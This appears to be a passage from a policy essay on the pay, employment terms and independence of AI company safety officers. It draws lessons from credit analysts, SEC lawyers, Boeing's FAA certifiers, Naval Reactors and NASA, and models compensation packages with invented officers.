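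That contrast makes innocent explanations less plausible, because an analyst who was simply optimistic would have been generous to everyone. But the study concerns a small group. The economist Elisabeth Kempf says analysts rarely rate their future employer before they move, according to ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center.

In *The Job Rating Game* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2019), Kempf studied how the chance of a better job affects analysts who may never get one. She looked at moves to investment banks that underwrite securities (arrange their sale to investors). When an analyst's chance of being hired by such a bank rose by one standard deviation, their ratings became 38% to 44% more accurate. Kempf also found some signs of favouritism like those in the earlier study. She attributes the improvement to analysts working harder to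 show their ability, because banks want to hire good analysts.

Lawyers at the SEC, the US securities regulator, have a similar incentive because they can earn much more at private firms that defend companies against the agency. *The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) followed the careers of SEC lawyers who brought civil cases over false accounts. The 2014 version of the study covered 336 lawyers and 284 cases between 1990 and 2007.

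About 31% of the SEC lawyers left for private law firms. Those who joined firms with a large practice in SEC cases had been tougher while at the agency. Compared with cases handled by lawyers whose next firm was at the median for SEC work, cases handled by those whose next firm was at the 75th percentile had 28% higher damages, were 6.8% more likely to involve criminal proceedings, and were 7.4% more likely to include charges against the chief executive personally. deHaan and colleagues think lawyers may pursue cases hard partly to show future employers how capable they are.

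They also found hints of leniency. Some results were weaker among lawyers based in Washington, close to the agency's leaders, and among those who later joined firms with many former SEC staff. A larger problem is that the study covers only cases the SEC chose to bring. A lawyer could have done a future employer a favour by letting an investigation lapse before it reached court. Michael Smallberg of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, made this objection to The New York Times, although he did not dispute the findings themselves. Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, later judged the research on the SEC's revolving door inconclusive.

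The results conflict less than they appear to, because the future employers wanted different things. A company about to hire the credit analyst who rates it gains from a generous rating. A law firm gains from hiring someone who can build a strong case, and is not harmed if that person was hard on another firm's client.

A safety officer who leaves for a rival laboratory is in neither position, because she has been checking her old employer and could not have done the rival a favour by approving a bad model. Her hopes of a job there could make her more thorough or more lenient, depending on the kind of officer the rival wants. Someone at an outside group such as METR who assesses a laboratory and hopes to work there is more like the credit analysts. The cooling-off periods in OpenAI's protocols for outside assessors should help with that conflict of interest.

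### Boeing's in-house certifiers

An AI safety officer's closest equivalent in another industry may be a Boeing engineer who certifies Boeing's aircraft. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can't check every part of every design, so it delegates some of the work to the manufacturer's staff. They act on the FAA's behalf "while remaining on the Boeing payroll", as the engineers' union SPEEA put it in 2024. More than 1,000 people at Boeing belong to the unit that does this work, which includes approving designs, witnessing tests and inspecting aircraft.

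After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019, Congress ordered an independent review by a panel of experts. The panel held more than 250 interviews, considered seven surveys and read over 4,000 pages of Boeing documents. It published its findings in February 2024 in the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*.

Boeing had already reorganised the unit to protect its members from pressure. The experts thought this had helped and praised the company's message that members should be independent. But managers could still retaliate through members' salaries and furlough rankings. Some members said their managers had started treating them differently or had changed their assignments without being asked to. The experts warned that raising safety concerns, or making decisions the company disliked, could limit a member's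 career.

Boeing only partly put the new reporting lines into practice. Some engineers had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones. Boeing also involved the company supervisors who controlled engineers' pay and promotion in the annual review of the engineers' work for the FAA. A supervisor could therefore assess a decision that an engineer had made on the FAA's behalf and that had delayed the supervisor's own project.

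Reporting a problem was difficult too. Managers who decided on pay and discipline could also end up investigating safety reports from their own part of the company. Many employees doubted that Boeing's "Speak Up" system was anonymous and preferred to tell their manager. That can work well if the manager is sympathetic, but the experts could not confirm that anyone systematically recorded and resolved concerns raised this way.

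Boeing's certifiers could not always rely even on the regulator's support. FAA staff described cases in which their managers had reached agreements with Boeing that overruled both the certifiers and the FAA's oversight team, without consulting either.

Executives had little financial reason to fix this. Product safety accounted for about 4% of their annual incentive award for 2022. The experts found that long-term awards required executives to complete safety training, which is much easier than building safer aircraft.

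Two months after the review, SPEEA accused Boeing of retaliating against two engineers who worked on the FAA's behalf. The engineers had argued with their supervisors for six months over company practices, and Boeing eventually had to re-evaluate its engineering work, according to Fortune (2024). Boeing replied that its investigators had interviewed more than a dozen witnesses and found no evidence for the accusation. The case shows how hard retaliation is to prove, even when the engineers' technical objection has led the company to re-evaluate its work.

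In September 2024 the FAA accepted all 53 of the experts' recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing alone. In its response to the *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024), the FAA said that it and Boeing were acting on the recommendations and that it was tracking each one. Boeing's earlier reorganisation had shown that completing a recommendation does not necessarily remove the fear that prompted it.

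The experts did not measure how often fear changed a decision. They had no comparison group at another manufacturer, and employees with a grievance may have been more willing to talk. Their findings are good evidence that people felt pressure, but much weaker evidence that unsafe designs were approved because of it.

### How well the findings transfer to AI companies

How much we can learn about safety officers from each finding depends on how closely the job studied resembles theirs and how convincingly the research separates cause from coincidence. The ranking below gives more weight to the similarity of the jobs.

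| Rank | Finding | Resemblance to a safety officer's job | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Boeing's certifiers feared for their pay and careers | Very close | Many interviews, no comparison group |
| 2 | People's judgement shifted towards the side they worked for | Close | Random assignment, but small and artificial |
| 3 | Pollution auditors became more truthful under a new system | Moderate | Large field experiment, but several changes at once |
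| 4 | Firms that granted more options had fewer whistleblowers | Moderate | Correlation, with other possible explanations |
| 5 | Banks with powerful risk officers took less risk | Moderate | Correlation, and a legal requirement had no clear effect |
| 6 | Hopes of another job changed how strict people were | Loose | Results in both directions |

This section starts with Boeing because its certifiers, like AI safety officers, are technical experts who judge their employer's product while colleagues wait to sell it. The certifiers are better protected than most safety officers, since their authority comes from a government agency and Boeing has procedures against interfering with them. Safety officers without such protection could reasonably be at least as afraid as the certifiers are.

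For outside assessors, the pollution experiment would come first instead, because METR and similar groups need a laboratory's permission to do their work, much as Gujarat's auditors needed a factory to hire them. The study of credit analysts would also move up, since an assessor may later want a job at the company being assessed.

Equity comes only fourth, although it is the tie that involves the most money. None of these studies compared people with large and small stakes making the same safety judgement. The calculation that a larger stake raises the risk an officer will accept is plausible, but it rests more on arithmetic and assumptions than on observed behaviour. There is better evidence that working for the company changes people's judgement and that they worry about the managers who control their pay. If Petra's company halved her shares but left her launch-minded manager in charge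 of her salary and performance rating, it would have addressed the tie with weaker evidence behind it.

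## How Naval Reactors employs and pays its staff

Unlike Boeing's certifiers, the engineers who check private companies' work for Naval Reactors are on the government's payroll. The office dates from the late 1940s, when Captain (later Admiral) Hyman Rickover and a few other naval officers set out to power a submarine with a reactor.

Naval Reactors' headquarters in Washington has roughly 500 staff, according to the U.S. Navy's recruiting page *Naval Reactors Engineer*. They direct much larger organisations. The Department of Energy's *Powering the Navy* puts the combined staff of the two research laboratories, Bettis and Knolls, at nearly 8,000, and that of the six nuclear shipyards at about 70,000. Contractors run both laboratories, and private companies own two of the shipyards.

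This section explains the office's arrangements through the career of Ruth, an engineer at headquarters. Carl does similar work at Bettis, a laboratory near Pittsburgh that the government owns and the engineering company Fluor operates. Both engineers are invented, but the rules and pay rates are real.

### Selection and training

Ruth applies while she is studying physics at university. Three senior engineers or officers from different parts of headquarters interview her, mostly about technical subjects. The director then interviews her and decides whether to hire her. Krahn, a former engineer on the staff, describes this process in *Naval Reactors (NR)*. The interviewers have no set questions, though they might ask her to solve a calculus problem or explain a principle of thermodynamics. They care most about intelligence, forcefulness and common sense. Forcefulness matters because an overseer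 who spots a fault has to hold her position when others argue against her.

From the 1960s, the office preferred to train its own engineers instead of hiring experienced ones. Ruth has therefore never worked for any of the contractors and has no old colleagues there whose work she must now judge. She also has no professional reputation outside the office, which makes her more dependent on it.

Once Naval Reactors accepts a student, the Navy pays her more than $4,000 a month for up to 18 months while she finishes her degree, plus a $15,000 signing bonus. In return, she commits to five years' service. She spends five weeks learning to be a naval officer, nine weeks in classes at headquarters and two weeks at a training reactor. She then spends six months at the Bettis Reactor Engineering School and about three weeks at a shipyard.

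In Krahn's time, students at the school had to design a reactor as their final project and show that it would shut down safely with one control rod stuck outside the core. Most of their teachers were working engineers from the laboratory. Carl's colleagues would therefore teach Ruth much of what she later uses to check their work. This dependence would be worrying if her training stopped there.

Back at headquarters, senior engineers question her about the principles behind her assignments and how her decisions would affect ships at sea. If she satisfies them, she earns signature authority, the power to approve contractors' proposals on the office's behalf. The office treats an officer's first two to five years as a trial and doesn't keep those who fail it. After that, if someone is struggling, the office moves them to work they can do or removes them.

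Fluor has no influence over Ruth's career, but Naval Reactors has some over Carl's. Fluor's managers pay and rate him and can dismiss him, though contractors seldom make major personnel changes without first talking to Naval Reactors. The office also sets selection and training requirements for some of the contractors' safety jobs.

### Technical direction and management oversight

Suppose Carl's team finds small cracks in a pump and recommends leaving it in service for two more years. Under management oversight, a government official would check whether the team had followed an approved procedure, met its deadline and had a colleague review the calculations. If so, the official would accept the recommendation.

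Ruth practises technical direction. She asks how fast the cracks are growing, which tests support that estimate and what would happen if the pump failed at sea. Other groups at headquarters, such as the specialists in the pump's metal, also comment. Ruth can then approve the recommendation, ask for more tests or have the pump replaced. If the headquarters engineers can't agree, the director decides. Krahn says the rest of the Department of Energy and its predecessors supervised contractors through management oversight, and considers the difference between the two approaches fundamental.

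Ruth can do this only if she understands the pump about as well as Carl does, which is why the office insists that its engineers match the contractors' best. If they didn't, the office would rely too heavily on the contractors' proposals and struggle to tell where a contractor was weak. Ruth's separate salary would then be little protection, because she would have to take Carl's word for the analysis, and a manager at Fluor who wanted to leave the pump alone would need to influence only Carl.

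Headquarters also controls the technical requirements and usually refuses to waive them. If a requirement turns out to be too narrow, headquarters prefers to rewrite it. This helps someone in Ruth's position, who would otherwise have to argue over each exception while a ship waited.

### Working at the contractor's site

Some years later, Ruth becomes one of the office's representatives at a contractor's site. She first spends one to two years as an assistant and takes written and oral examinations. The representative in charge must endorse her before headquarters will give her a site of her own.

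She watches the work every day and can order it to stop. If she orders a training reactor shut down over a safety problem, it can't restart until the director agrees. She rarely needs to use this power, because the contractor's managers would much rather stop a job themselves than explain to the director why she had to.

Representatives can also reach the director without going through other managers. Under Rickover they wrote to him privately every week and became known as "Rickover's spies", according to the foreword to Duncan's *Rickover and the Nuclear Navy* (1990). If a representative wrote that she had little confidence in a repair, nobody could soften that to "some open questions" before Rickover read it.

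After years of working beside Carl, Ruth might still come to see the laboratory's problems as her own. The office limits this risk by bringing representatives back to headquarters after a tour, where a successful one can expect a senior management job. Her next promotion depends on people in Washington rather than on whether the laboratory's staff liked working with her.

### What Ruth earns

Ruth starts as a naval officer, so her basic pay depends on her rank and length of service. These are the 2026 rates from DFAS's official table, *Basic Pay*. Officers also receive tax-free allowances for housing and food.

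| Rank and service | Monthly basic pay | Yearly basic pay |
|---|---|---|
| Ensign, newly commissioned | $4,150 | $49,802 |
| Lieutenant, over 4 years | $7,383 | $88,592 |
| Commander, over 16 years | $11,391 | $136,696 |
| Captain, over 20 years | $13,751 | $165,013 |
| Admiral | $19,000 | $227,999 |

Ruth's basic pay over her first five years comes to about $329,000 if the Navy promotes her after two years and again after four, which is the usual pace. Petra earns $400,000 a year in salary alone. An admiral running Naval Reactors gets less than half the salary OpenAI advertised for its head of preparedness.

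The Navy pays nuclear-trained officers extra to stay. In February 2025 it raised its continuation bonus to $50,000 a year for submarine, surface, aviation and engineering officers who sign a contract, normally for at least three years. Officers who hold or have completed a major command can get $60,000. The announcement, the U.S. Navy's *Change to Nuclear Officer Bonus and Incentive Pay Rates* (2025), does not list headquarters engineers separately, so Ruth might not qualify. Officers without such a contract can receive $10,000 to $22,000 a year in incentive pay, according to *Navy Nuclear Officer Bonuses*. The legal authority to pay the continuation bonus expires on 31 December 2026 unless Congress extends it, according to DFAS's *Duration of Authority*.

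A continuation bonus resembles vesting, since people get it for staying, but Petra's shares vest at $2.5 million a year, 50 times the standard bonus. The bonus is also a fixed amount, so it doesn't grow when a contractor's profits rise or a ship sails on time.

The military pension gives officers a stronger reason to stay. An officer who joined recently and retires as a commander after 20 years would receive about $56,000 a year for life at 2026 pay rates, or $2.2 million over 40 years. One who leaves after 19 years gets only her retirement savings account. This vesting cliff is as steep as some in the technology industry. But the Navy pays the pension, and Ruth can earn it in any Navy job, so losing her place at Naval Reactors would not by itself cost her the pension.

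She can also leave the Navy and stay at headquarters as a civilian. In February 2026 the office advertised a senior engineering post at $143,913 to $197,200, according to the National Nuclear Security Administration's *General Engineer (Final Assembly and Testing) Job in Washington Navy Yard, DC* (2026). The job was open to the public, so the office sometimes looks outside for experienced engineers. That post is on the Department of Energy's payroll, but other civilian engineers work for the Navy. Naval Sea Systems Command's *Supv Nuclear Engineer* (2026) describes one such job, a supervisor's post that calls for experience in evaluating contractors' work.

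Suppose Ruth earns $170,000 as a civilian and would be out of work for six months if the office dismissed her. If objecting to Carl's recommendation raised that risk by 10 percentage points, her expected loss would be $8,500. The same increase in risk would cost Petra an expected $400,000. Ruth's risk is probably lower as well, because most federal civil servants can appeal a dismissal after a probationary period. Her raises still depend partly on ratings from supervisors who work for the same office.

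### Shares and later jobs

Federal criminal law forbids Ruth to work on a matter that would affect her finances or those of her spouse or minor children. An exemption covers holdings of up to $15,000 in the listed shares of the companies directly involved. If she inherited $50,000 of shares in General Dynamics, which owns the submarine builder Electric Boat, she would have to sell most of them, get a waiver or leave Electric Boat's work to colleagues.

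The same law applies once she starts negotiating for a job. If she discusses one with Fluor, she must stop working on matters that affect the company. But the law does not apply if she merely hopes Fluor will hire her in five years.

Once she leaves, Ruth may never represent Fluor before the government on a specific contract or dispute in which she had a substantial personal role. The ban lasts two years for matters that were only under her official responsibility in her last year. Another law bars people who held certain senior roles on a contract above $10 million from accepting pay from that contractor for a year. Retired admirals of the director's rank may not lobby the Defense Department for two years. However, Ruth could often join Fluor straight away and advise its staff behind the scenes.

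On its recruiting page, the Navy promises engineers excellent prospects after they leave. Three of Rickover's senior engineers, Harry Mandil, Robert Panoff and Theodore Rockwell, left in 1964 and founded MPR Associates, a nuclear engineering company. Kirkland Donald, the director from 2004 to 2012, later chaired the board of Huntington Ingalls, which owns the Newport News shipyard. John Richardson, who succeeded Donald, later joined the board of BWX Technologies, which makes parts for naval reactors.

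These careers don't show that anyone went easy on a contractor while in office. The studies of credit analysts and SEC lawyers found that hoping for a later job can make a checker either stricter or more lenient.

### The director's eight-year term

Executive Order 12344 took effect on 1 February 1982, the day after Rickover retired. It puts one person in charge of the programme in two government departments for an eight-year term (Reagan Library, 1982). The director may be a civilian or a naval officer but must have technical experience in naval nuclear propulsion.

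In the Navy, the director reports to the Chief of Naval Operations, its most senior officer, and can go directly to the secretary of the Navy. The director also heads the programme in the Department of Energy and has direct access to the energy secretary. The president must approve the appointment, and the two secretaries can end it early only if both agree.

If the Navy secretary wants an aircraft carrier at sea but the director refuses to clear its reactor, the secretary can't dismiss the director without the energy secretary's agreement. The energy secretary doesn't deploy ships, and the Energy Department shares responsibility for the reactor's safety. Both secretaries work for the president, though, so the arrangement protects the director better against pressure from the Navy than from the White House.

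A president can normally revoke an earlier president's executive order, but Congress provided in 1984, and again in 1999, that this one would stay in force until changed by law. The current provision, the U.S. Code's *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program* (2025), dates from 18 December 2025.

Richardson served less than three years of the eight-year term before he became Chief of Naval Operations. Nobody removed him for an unwelcome decision, but his promotion shows that a director may still hope to advance in the Navy. Most of the other directors retired after the job, which probably helped their independence as much as the fixed term did.

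### Rickover's gifts

Rickover drew a government salary for more than 60 years and still accepted gifts from a contractor. In 1985 a Navy board found that General Dynamics had given him gifts worth $67,628 over 16 years, including jewellery, furniture and knives. John Lehman, the Navy secretary, censured him and fined the company ten times that amount. Rickover said his conscience was clear and that no gift had ever affected his decisions.

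There is some reason to believe him. In the 1970s he fought Electric Boat's claims for hundreds of millions of dollars in extra payments and pressed for an investigation into possible fraud. If General Dynamics hoped that about $4,200 a year in gifts would make him lenient, they had little effect. Lehman was not a neutral judge either, since he had pushed Rickover into retirement three years before. But experiments by Moore and colleagues found that people are poor judges of their own bias, so Rickover's clear conscience doesn't settle whether the gifts influenced him.

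He passed some of the gifts on to politicians, whose support had protected the programme for decades. Those gifts helped Naval Reactors more than they enriched him. Current federal rules would forbid nearly all of them, because an employee can usually accept no more than $20 at a time, or $50 a year, from a contractor.

### Depending on the director

Rickover ran the programme for more than three decades, and people's careers depended heavily on his opinion of them. In the foreword to Duncan's book, a former submarine officer who had supported Rickover from the start calls his interviews legendary for their "invective, unfairness, and personal destructiveness". According to the foreword, naval officers and industry executives could lose their jobs if they failed to realise that Rickover had the last word. He also got rid of each potential successor.

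The Navy's promotion system made Rickover's staff more dependent on him. The Navy expected engineering officers to change jobs every three or four years, which Rickover thought was too little time to master nuclear work. He won longer postings for them, but these ruined their chances of promotion. According to Krahn, they either left Naval Reactors or resigned from the Navy and stayed as civilians. Someone who had given up a naval career to stay had a lot to lose by falling out with Rickover.

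Later directors seem to have been easier to contradict. By his staff's own account, Admiral Frank Bowman, director until 2004, was suspicious when they said that nobody disagreed about a problem. Officers at headquarters wear civilian clothes, so when an ensign who is an expert on metals argues with a captain who isn't, neither sees the other's rank.

Even so, the director makes the final decision on hiring Ruth and hears about her progress. In Krahn's time, the clearest sign of success at headquarters was reporting directly to the director. Engineers there have strong support when they think a contractor is wrong, but fewer people to turn to when they think the director is wrong.

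### Builders who judge their own reactors

Naval Reactors directs the design of the reactors it judges. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses civilian power plants but not the Navy's reactors. If Ruth approved the pump's design ten years ago and now suspects it was a mistake, she has to report that she and her office may have been wrong, and her government salary doesn't make that easier.

The office also needs the ships to sail. Its first prototype submarine reactor, in Idaho, had so many automatic safety cut-offs that it kept shutting down, so Rickover had some of them disabled. He may well have been right, because a reactor that shuts down needlessly can endanger a submarine, but his career depended on the reactor whose safety he was judging.

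An accident could also do the programme great harm. The Navy's nuclear ships can visit more than 150 ports in over 50 countries, and the Department of Energy attributes this access to their environmental record. Rickover had made enough enemies in the Navy to expect that even a small accident would end his career. This is like a large L in the formula for Petra's decision, where L is the loss that an accident would cause. The prospect of such a loss gives Naval Reactors staff a strong reason to prevent reactor accidents. They have much less reason to ask whether the Navy needs so many nuclear ships, or to dwell on harm that nobody would blame on a reactor.

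Ruth therefore does not depend on Fluor's profits, but she does depend on the programme's success. If Congress decided that nuclear ships were too expensive or too dangerous, she and Carl could both lose their jobs.

### NASA had government pay too

The space shuttle *Columbia* broke apart on 1 February 2003 as it returned to Earth, killing all seven people on board. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) used Naval Reactors as one of its models for better ways to organise safety work.

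While *Columbia* was in orbit, engineers asked for pictures of the wing, but managers refused. Boeing engineers estimated the damage with a computer model, although the foam was about 400 times larger than the objects the model could handle. Safety staff in the meetings were largely silent. NASA's own safety staff were federal employees under the same conflict-of-interest laws as Ruth, so pay from a contractor can't explain why they failed to challenge the analysis.

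The investigators blamed the way NASA had divided authority and money. The shuttle programme controlled the schedule, the budget, the technical requirements and any exceptions to them, and it funded much of the safety work. Government auditors had warned in 1990 that safety offices at NASA's field centres got most of their money from the activities they were checking. NASA had also handed more technical work to contractors in the 1990s and lost many of the people who could have questioned that work. By 2003 the programme had waivers for 3,233 components whose failure could destroy the shuttle, and more than a third of those waivers had not been reviewed in ten years.

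The board found that technical experts at Naval Reactors controlled the safety requirements, and that managers responsible for a ship's cost and schedule could not overrule them. It recommended that NASA create an independent technical authority with the sole power to grant waivers. The authority would check that each shuttle was ready for launch, get its money directly from NASA headquarters and have no responsibility for cost or schedule. This would separate safety from production more strictly than Naval Reactors does, since Naval Reactors has to deliver reactors as well as judge them.

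Several people on the investigation already knew how the office worked, and may also have been inclined to admire it. The board's executive secretary, Theron Bradley, had worked at the office's headquarters from 1969 to 2002, and at least four of the support analysts came from the naval nuclear programme, according to the Naval Reactors Historical Association's *2003 Columbia Accident Investigation Board Report*. NASA was interested in the Navy before the accident. Its *NNBE Progress Report 2* (2003) dates the start of a joint study to August 2002. The office's director was more cautious than the investigators and told Congress, in testimony that the Naval Reactors Historical Association reproduces, that he was not qualified to suggest changes at NASA.

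The Navy's safety record is impressive, but we can't tell from it which arrangement produced it. By 2003 the Navy's reactors had run for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. If the true risk had been one accident in every 1,800 reactor-years, the Navy would still have had about a 5% chance of reaching that total without an accident. With the roughly 100 reactors it was running, that rate would mean an accident about every 18 years.

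Comparing the two agencies does help to separate the effect of pay from the effects of other arrangements.

| Arrangement | Naval Reactors | NASA's shuttle safety staff in 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Government pay | Yes | Yes |
| Main contractors with one dominant customer for this work | Yes | Yes |
| Budget outside the control of the managers they check | Yes, for ship managers | Largely not |
| Final say over technical requirements | Yes | No |
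| Expertise to match the contractors' | Yes | Weakened by outsourcing |

NASA also had government pay and a dominant customer, so those two factors alone can't explain why Naval Reactors did better. The other three factors are more plausible explanations, but shuttles and submarines differ in so many ways that comparing two agencies can't show which mattered most.

Pay does explain why Ruth's income stays the same when she rejects Carl's recommendation, and why nobody at Fluor can lower her rating for it. The law on the director's appointment makes it harder for an impatient Navy secretary to overrule Ruth by replacing the director. Because the office controls its own budget, it doesn't have to ask a shipbuilding manager for money to check that manager's ship.

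Fluor answers her questions partly because the US Navy is the only customer for the laboratories' main work, and a contractor that hides a problem could lose the next contract. In the early 2000s, Naval Reactors paid its laboratory contractors a fee fixed in advance according to the amount of work, with no bonus for meeting a deadline. Shipyards, however, could earn more by finishing on time and within budget. The Navy also has less power over the shipyards, because only two in the country build nuclear ships. For example, it could fine General Dynamics over its gifts to Rickover, but it still needed the company's submarines.

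## Pay and employment terms for an independent safety officer

An AI company can copy some of the terms that protect Ruth, though it can't have the Navy pay its safety officers. Suppose Petra's company wants to hire another safety officer, Nora, who is also invented. For this job, it usually offers a salary of $500,000 and $5 million in shares that vest over four years.

### Cash instead of shares

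If the company pays Nora only in cash, she loses no money when the share price falls. European Union law already applies a milder version of this idea to banks. It requires them to pay staff in control functions, such as risk and compliance, for meeting the goals of their own function, "independent of the performance of the business areas they control". British banks must follow the same rule. The European Banking Authority adds that most of the control staff's pay should be fixed.

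EU law generally requires senior bank staff, including heads of risk, to take at least half of any large bonus in shares or something similar. A head of risk with a €500,000 salary and a €200,000 bonus would therefore receive at least €100,000 in this form, equal to a fifth of her salary. Nora's usual offer includes shares worth ten times her salary. A large bank also has many businesses, so vetoing one deal barely moves its share price. An AI company may depend on one or two models, so owning its shares is close to owning part of the product Nora is judging.

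US rules for the outside accountants who audit a company's books are much stricter. Members of the audit team, the managers above them, and their spouses and dependants may not own any shares in the company, though they may invest in a diversified fund that includes it. The fee can't depend on what the audit finds. These rules don't apply to a company's own internal auditors or to people who audit AI models.

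Companies like paying in shares because it saves cash and gives people a reason to stay. Saving cash matters less to Anthropic than it used to. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), the company estimates that it will keep about $117 billion from its listing and the accompanying private share sale.

A company could get around a cash-only rule by paying Nora a bonus for on-time launches, or by letting her expect a large share grant when she moves to a product team. She could also have a stake in the company by buying shares through a broker or being married to an engineer who owns many. The contract would have to cover her household, as the audit rules do, and bar share grants for a year or two after she leaves the post.

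### Shares she already owns

If the company promoted one of its own engineers to the post, she might already hold $10 million in its shares. She could sell them and put the money into a diversified fund. A private company would have to buy the shares itself or find another buyer, and a listed one would have to release her from any lock-up.

Selling the shares is expensive because of tax. If they were worth $2 million when they vested, she has a gain of $8 million, and federal and California taxes could take almost $3 million of it. US government officials who have to sell shares to avoid a conflict of interest can apply to postpone the tax if they reinvest in a diversified fund or government bonds, but private employees can't. Some investors use an exchange fund, which swaps shares in one company for a stake in a pool of many. That also postpones the tax, but people usually have to stay in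 the pool for seven years, and its managers may not want more shares in a popular AI company.

The company might convert the officer's unvested shares into cash at today's price but pay it on the old vesting schedule. The payout would then no longer depend on the share price, but she would still lose any unpaid money if the company dismissed her. To remove that risk too, the company would have to pay her at once or guarantee the payments even if she leaves. An informal promise to compensate her later if the shares soar would give her a stake in the share price again.

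### Deferred pay

A company that defers some of its safety officer's pay for a few years can withhold that money if she turns out to have hidden a failed test. To keep the deferred pay independent of the share price, the company could promise to increase it by whatever the same sum would have earned in government bonds.

In the US, employees can usually avoid paying tax upfront on deferred pay only if the company's creditors could claim the money in a bankruptcy. Nora would therefore lose her deferred pay if an accident bankrupted the company, but gain nothing if a launch doubled the share price. For a safety officer, sharing in the company's losses is more useful than sharing in its gains. But deferred pay could backfire at a struggling company that needs a launch to survive, because she would put her own money at risk by blocking the launch.

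Managers could also abuse the power to withhold deferred pay. If the contract lets them keep the money for "misconduct" and they decide what counts, deferred pay gives them the same leverage over the officer as unvested equity. The contract should limit forfeiture to dishonesty and have someone with no stake in the launch decide whether it occurred.

### Who sets her pay and who can dismiss her

EU law requires a bank's remuneration committee, or its supervising directors if it has none, to directly oversee the pay of senior risk and compliance officers. A bank can't remove its head of risk without the supervising directors' approval, and the head of risk can go to those directors without asking the chief executive. Britain has much the same rules.

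An AI company could give a committee of its directors the same powers over Nora. It would need to choose them carefully, because a director can own millions of dollars of the company's shares and still count as independent under Nasdaq's rules. Anthropic can also opt out of Nasdaq's requirement that independent directors set executives' pay, because it is a "controlled company" under the exchange's rules.

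Disinterested directors are part-time and would seldom see Nora work. If they ask the chief executive how she is doing and accept the answer, he still controls her pay. They could ask outside reviewers to assess her work instead, but this would cost some money and the reviewers would need a lot of access. The directors should also set her budget and computing power, because a manager who can't cut her salary can still give her only enough for 20 test attacks.

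### A fixed term

A fixed term protects Nora from dismissal for an unwelcome decision, especially if the company can end it early only for serious misconduct or incompetence. The term should not be renewable, or she will spend its last year hoping to please whoever decides whether to renew it. The drawback is that a company may be stuck for years with someone who turns out to be bad at the job.

The easiest way for a company to get around a fixed term is to abolish the job. EU law already forbids technology companies to dismiss or penalise their data protection officers for doing their work. German law goes further and allows dismissal only for a serious reason. In 2018 the German company Leistritz dismissed its data protection officer, saying it was reorganising and would outsource the work. She sued, and in 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that member states may have a rule as strict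 as Germany's. An AI company that merged its safety teams could give the same explanation for removing Nora, so her contract should treat the loss of her duties as a dismissal.

A company can also remove an officer by promoting her to another job. Such promotions are hard to forbid and sometimes good for everyone, but the directors could at least ask her privately whether she wanted to move.

### Severance and the right to criticise

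Guaranteed severance limits what Nora loses if the company dismisses her anyway. A large lump sum would be a mistake, because if she received 18 months' pay and found an equally good job in six months, she would profit from being dismissed and might try to provoke it. Monthly payments reduced by whatever she earns elsewhere avoid this problem, though they give her less reason to look for well-paid work.

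The company could accuse Nora of misconduct to avoid paying her, and outsiders might be unable to tell whether the accusation was true, as with OpenAI's dismissals in October 2026. Her contract could require the company to keep paying her until an arbitrator accepted by both sides has ruled on the accusation. If the company won, it might struggle to get the money back.

The officer's severance must not depend on a promise not to criticize the company. Without a nondisparagement clause, the company loses some protection from unfair criticism, but it can still respond, and it can sue if a former officer publishes damaging lies. It could also still prevent much of her criticism through a confidentiality agreement that covers almost everything she knows, or by pressing her to sign a "mutual" nondisparagement agreement as she leaves. The contract should therefore list what is confidential and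 rule out any later nondisparagement clause.

### An employer outside the company

An outside body could employ Nora and station her at the company. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises US national banks, stations some of its examiners at the largest banks and pays them from fees it charges all the banks it oversees. A bank therefore can't cut an examiner's salary or save money by asking for a cheaper one.

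Each AI company's fee could depend on how much computing power it uses for training. The body would have to assign the officers itself. If companies could choose among several bodies, the most lenient would get the most work, as happened with Gujarat's pollution auditors.

Employment by an outside body loosens more of the officer's ties to the company than any other arrangement, but it gives her a new employer with its own interests. A body whose budget depends on the industry's growth won't be eager to recommend that the industry stop. The company can also weaken the officer without changing her pay, by giving her access late or by discussing the real problems in meetings she doesn't attend.

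### One package in numbers

The usual offer would pay Nora $7 million over four years at today's share price, $2 million of it in salary. Suppose the company instead offers her $1.2 million a year, all in cash, for a total of $4.8 million over a four-year term. Each year she receives $900,000 straight away and $300,000 two years later, and she forfeits the deferred part only for dishonesty. Disinterested directors decide her pay and removal, and severance covers up to 18 months of full pay, minus her earnings elsewhere.

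After two years she considers blocking a launch. As in Petra's case, suppose that blocking it would lower the share price by 3% and raise her chance of dismissal by 10 percentage points. If the company dismissed her, she would be out of work for six months and then join a nonprofit at $200,000 a year. The table compares her package with the usual offer, and with an offer that converts all the shares into cash but gives her no other protection. It assumes that the share price hasn't changed since she joined and that she has sold no shares.

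| | Usual offer | Same value, all in cash | Nora's package |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four years' pay at today's share price | $7 million | $7 million | $4.8 million |
| Four years' pay if the price triples | $17 million | $7 million | $4.8 million |
| Loss from a 3% fall in the price | $150,000 | None | None |
| Expected loss from dismissal | $320,000 | $320,000 | $50,000 |
| Total cost of blocking | $470,000 | $320,000 | $50,000 |
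| Chance of an accident at which she blocks | 7.6% | 8.4% | 3% |

The last row adds the risk of dismissal to the earlier formula. As before, an accident would halve the share price, and Nora would pay $5 million to prevent the harm and $100,000 to spare users the delay.

Converting the shares into cash and changing nothing else makes her slightly more lenient, because she still has $3.5 million of future pay to lose if the company dismisses her but no longer has shares that would lose value in an accident. Most of the improvement in her own package comes from the severance. Without it, her expected loss from dismissal would be $210,000 and she would block at 6.2%.

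These results depend heavily on the guessed risk of being dismissed for objecting. If that risk were zero, the threshold would be 3.3% under the usual offer and 2% under either cash offer, so the severance would make no difference.

### The danger of needless blocking

If Nora's job were completely secure, blocking a launch would cost her no money. Only her concern for users would discourage her from doing it, and she could easily give delays too little weight. Suppose that delaying a model would cost users and shareholders $300 million, and an accident would cost its victims $10 billion. Someone who counted everyone's losses equally would block the launch if the chance of an accident were above 3%. If Nora would pay $5 million to prevent the accident but only $10,000 to prevent the delay, she would block it above 0.2%, which is 15 times too strict. Economists have long made a similar complaint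 about drug regulators, who get the blame when an approved drug kills people but rarely when patients die waiting for a good one.

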